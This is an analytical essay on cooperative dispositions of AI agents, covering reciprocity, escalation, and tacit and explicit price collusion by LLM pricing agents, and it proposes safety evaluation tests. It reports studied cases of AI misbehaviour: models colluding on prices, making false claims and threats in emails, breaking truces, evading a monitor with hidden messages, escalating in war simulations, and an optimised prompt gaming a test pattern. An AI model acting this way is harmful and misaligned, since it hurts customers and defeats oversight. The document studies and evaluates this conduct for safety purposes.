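Five models could identify the choice that earned them more points in at least 99.7 per cent of cases. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of decisions where helping lost it points, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would lose it 0.05 points and always helped when helping would gain it 0.05 points.

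Cooperative ability is also a poor guide to safety because the same skills can serve different ends. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that agents can use cooperative skills to shut others out, and that some of these skills are close to those needed for coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* therefore asks researchers for measures that distinguish desirable from undesirable uses of a capability.

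Raising Sol's share from 40 to 50 per cent would make it help every time, without any change in its disposition. Incentives like this are the better tool where others can see and reward the help. But Malenfant's game represents work that is hard to observe, such as checking a plan for risks that affect somebody else. Disposition matters most for such work, because it is hard to know which acts deserve the reward.

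### Measuring and shaping dispositions

This is the weakest premise. Training can certainly change how agents play, as the experiments with Advantage Alignment and moral rewards showed. Hammond and colleagues cite similar results from simpler learning agents, which cooperated more when they gave more weight to future rewards or were averse to unequal outcomes. They also suggest changing the training data or process to make models less vengeful and less likely to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss.

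Measuring a cooperative disposition is harder, because changes in layout, units or partners can alter a model's behaviour. Fable 5 almost always helped when Malenfant scripted the partner to do its part. In the full game, where the partner might not do so, Fable 5 helped in 56 per cent of episodes when the fee was zero and in 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that current models' tendencies come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, and are probably a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes. A developer can therefore claim a safer disposition only for settings similar to those it has tested.

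### Three ways for agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failures. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one without being worse for another. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though we want them to compete. Niceness, retaliation and forgiveness have different effects in each case.

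| Failure | Niceness | Retaliation | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Little effect, since nobody gains by defecting | Harmful, since it punishes an honest mistake | Helpful, since the agents keep trying |
| Conflict | Helpful if the partner reciprocates | Deters exploitation but can escalate | Helpful after accidents, costly with exploiters |
| Collusion | Harmful to outsiders, since nobody breaks ranks first | Harmful to outsiders, since it enforces the arrangement | Harmful to outsiders, since it repairs the arrangement |

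A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows why a cooperative disposition does little to prevent miscoordination. They trained one model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, but they needed a shared convention or a way to communicate, and punishing each other would not have helped.

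Collusion can also undermine AI safety methods in which one model checks another's work. A checker that overlooks another model's small violations in return for the same treatment is nice and forgiving, but useless as a checker. Such models might be able to collude without communicating openly. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 per cent of the time, even though an equally capable model was monitoring them.

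### An agent that others can exploit

The case for cooperative dispositions is strongest when it comes to conflict, but even there an agent can be too cooperative. An agent that negotiates for someone is spending that person's money. If it is easy to exploit, its users will soon switch to a tougher agent, and any safety benefit from the first agent will be lost.

This is a good argument against unconditional cooperation, but conditional cooperation avoids much of the loss, as it did in ContractSim. Users may sometimes gain by choosing an agent more cooperative than they are. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in some games, instructing agents to pursue something other than their users' true objectives can guarantee an improvement for everyone. However, a user would still need to trust that the other side's agent had received suitable instructions.

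### An agent that punishes

Conditional cooperation protects the user because the agent is prepared to punish, but punishment can make a conflict worse. Suppose two agents always answer a hostile act with one of equal force, but each perceives the other's acts as 20 per cent more forceful than they are. After ten responses, the force has grown to 6.2 times its original level, although neither agent meant to escalate. If each instead answers with 80 per cent of the force it perceives, every act has 96 per cent of the force of the one before, and the conflict gradually subsides.

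Retaliation also does damage when it harms agents other than the offender. In GovSim, when one agent took too much from the shared resource, others often took more in response, which hurt everyone and hastened the resource's collapse. The stakes are highest in military settings. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available and the starting conditions were neutral.

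These results are a reason to limit punishment but not to give it up, since other agents can exploit one that never punishes. Retaliation is safest when it falls only on the agent that defected, is somewhat milder than the offence, and stops once that agent cooperates again. The retaliating agent should also have good reason to believe the defection was deliberate. In a dispute over late deliveries, a mistaken punishment might lead to one lost order, and the two sides can recover. When a single mistaken response could be irreversible, a cooperative disposition does not replace human control over the decision.

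### Pricing agents that keep prices high

A more fundamental objection is that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else. Price-fixing is the standard example. Two sellers do better if both charge high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. So for the sellers, charging a high price is cooperation and cutting it is defection.

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would reach high prices without being told to. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each copy received data on both prices and on its own sales and profit, but the two could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

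The researchers ran each version of the instructions 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. In one version, they repeatedly told the agent not to undermine profitability, which led to profits close to those of a monopoly. In the other, they noted that a lower price usually sells more, which led to lower prices than the first version. A business owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

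The effect varies between models. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the instructions that stressed profitability and in 29 per cent of runs with the other instructions.

There is also evidence from real markets, although it concerns simpler algorithms. Hammond and colleagues describe research which found that, after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

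### The same disposition with and without customers

The market that Fish and colleagues used makes it possible to calculate who gains and who loses. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is about 1.93. The table shows the results per period if each seller can choose only between these two prices. The customers' benefit is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

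| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Customers' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 33.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| A high, B low | 11.8 | 36.8 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
| Both low | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |

For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 36.8, R = 33.8, P = 22.3 and S = 11.8. Grim trigger can sustain the high price if the continuation probability is at least 0.21. If a seller could choose any price, it would undercut to about 1.66 and earn 41.2, which would raise the threshold to 0.39. Competing shops expect the probability of meeting again the next day to be much higher than that.

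Two tit for tat sellers that start with the high price will keep it forever. Compared with competition, the sellers together gain about 23 per period and their customers lose about 39, so the customers would be best off with two sellers that always defect. Each trait that did well in Axelrod's tournaments hurts the customers. Niceness means that neither seller cuts its price first, retaliation makes a cut unprofitable, and forgiveness brings the high price back after a cut.

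Now suppose the same four payoffs belong to two farms that share a well. Cooperating means pumping less water, and nobody else depends on the well. The same two agents, making the same moves, again gain about 23 per period, but no one loses. An agent playing tit for tat responds only to its partner's last move, so it can't distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, it would also have to consider the people who are not playing.

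### Whether anyone enforces the high prices

High prices alone do not show that agents are using reciprocity, because the agents may have misread the market or settled on a round number. Fish and colleagues looked for reciprocity and found that an agent tended to lower its price after its competitor had done so. They also replaced some agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and those agents then set higher prices. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because their plans warned against price wars, but the result does not show that they would have punished a price cut.

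Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other seller's next moves in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy, a seller that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original.

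They used this test on small models they had trained against different rivals. Agents trained against tit for tat learned to keep their prices high. When two copies of such an agent played each other, they earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but neither responded to a 10 per cent price cut, so cutting prices was profitable. The agents had learned to avoid punishment without learning to punish, which would leave them open to exploitation by any other partner.

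Agents trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its price cuts. A pair of these agents earned almost the same profit as the other pair, 1.49 times the competitive level, but a 10 per cent cut now lost money. An observer could not tell the two pairs apart from their prices and profits. But the enforcement was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

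Tran and Yu also weaken part of the earlier evidence. A model they told to care only about the current period still lowered its price after its rival did, although it had no reason to deter anyone. Of the nine untrained pricing models they tested, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2. The results may differ because Tran and Yu ended their games much earlier, when prices in two sessions were still falling.

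Language models can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but the evidence that they do so through reciprocity is much weaker. If agents are enforcing high prices through reciprocity, a regulator has to make the arrangement unstable, whereas better information or a better model may be enough to lower prices if the agents have misread the market.

### Collusion in simulated businesses

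Agents that can write to each other collude more openly. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machines for a year. Across 13 models, 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. About a fifth of those involved collusion. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

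Li and colleagues did not count it as misconduct when agents pooled their orders to meet a supplier's minimum. Pooling orders required as much cooperation as fixing prices, but it did not come at the customers' expense.

Reciprocity also spread bad behaviour. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a partner had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 15.5 per cent. The figures are observational, so something else could have influenced both agents. Keeping promises was not clearly a good sign either, because agents carried out 57 per cent of the promises to send money or goods in misaligned emails, compared with 32 per cent of those in neutral ones.

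In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the sellers charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined similar schemes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi K3. Claude had recognised at one point that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels.

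Claude would rank as the least cooperative of the three by a simple count of broken agreements. But breaking a price-fixing agreement can help customers, though Sol's betrayal saved them only a cent. A safer agent would have refused to make the agreement.

### What makes collusion less likely

In Garra's experiment, telling agents in the prompt not to collude lowered prices but did not eliminate collusion. Making the agents expect to pay damages in proportion to the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect. Garra tested only one model, which colluded fairly weakly, so the ranking of the remedies may not hold for other models.

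*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing models from different vendors does not by itself reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a larger model with a smaller one slowed the rise in prices but hardly changed their final level. Pairing agents that differed in patience did disrupt collusion, presumably because an impatient seller gives less weight to future punishment.

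The law is clearer about explicit agreements than about tacit coordination. The US Justice Department maintains that existing cartel law fully applies to conduct that uses new technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). An email that proposes a minimum price looks like an ordinary attempt at price-fixing. Two agents that merely learn to match each other's prices have made no agreement, and Tran and Yu note that competition law may not cover them.

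### What the Foundation and developers ask for

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a desirable cooperative tendency should promote mutually beneficial outcomes even when some of the other agents are exploiters. The Foundation distinguishes this from pure altruism because it thinks that few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates. It does not classify punitiveness as good or bad, since punishing others can support cooperation in one context and cause conflict in another. It asks researchers to study whether a tendency survives further training and to argue rigorously that the tendency is desirable.

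The criteria of mutual benefit and resistance to exploitation rule out both the unconditional cooperator and the constant defector, but two sellers who fix prices could meet both. The required argument that a tendency is desirable therefore has to cover its effect on outsiders.

Developers' guidelines contain less about repeated dealings. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It may become suspicious of agents that behave badly, and it should not join other AI systems, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on whose instructions a model should follow. By default, a model should treat instructions in tool outputs or quoted text as information rather than orders, which also protects it from manipulation by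 other agents.

Anthropic's approach resembles conditional cooperation that starts friendly, but it leaves the model to judge how much bad behaviour to tolerate and when to forgive. Written guidelines do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models whose misaligned emails were mostly explicit proposals to collude.

### What a safety evaluation should report

A cooperation rate does not show who benefits from the cooperation, what sustains it or how easily someone could exploit it. An evaluation could also report the following results.

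| Result to report | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Response to a defection | Copy a running interaction, force the partner to defect once in the copy, and compare the agent's next moves |
| Loss to an exploiter | Pair the agent with an opponent designed to exploit it, and report both the user's loss and the opponent's gain |
| Recovery from accidents | Insert one unintended defection and count the rounds until cooperation resumes |
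| Effect on outsiders | Include customers or other affected people in the simulation and measure their gains and losses |
| Response to an invitation to collude | Have a partner propose a price floor, then record both the agent's answer and its later prices |
| Stability | Repeat the tests with other layouts, units, stories and partners |

Evaluators can't copy a real market, as the copying method requires, so they would have to test a deployed agent in a simulated replica or compare similar markets. Tran and Yu's test also includes only one defection, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated defections.

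Evaluators should also check how an agent achieves a good result. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompt for the model Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent. But the model now paid to uncover risks for its partner only 0.3 per cent of the time, down from 51 per cent. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the test: the unsafe option always looked the most attractive. When Malenfant changed the pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another.
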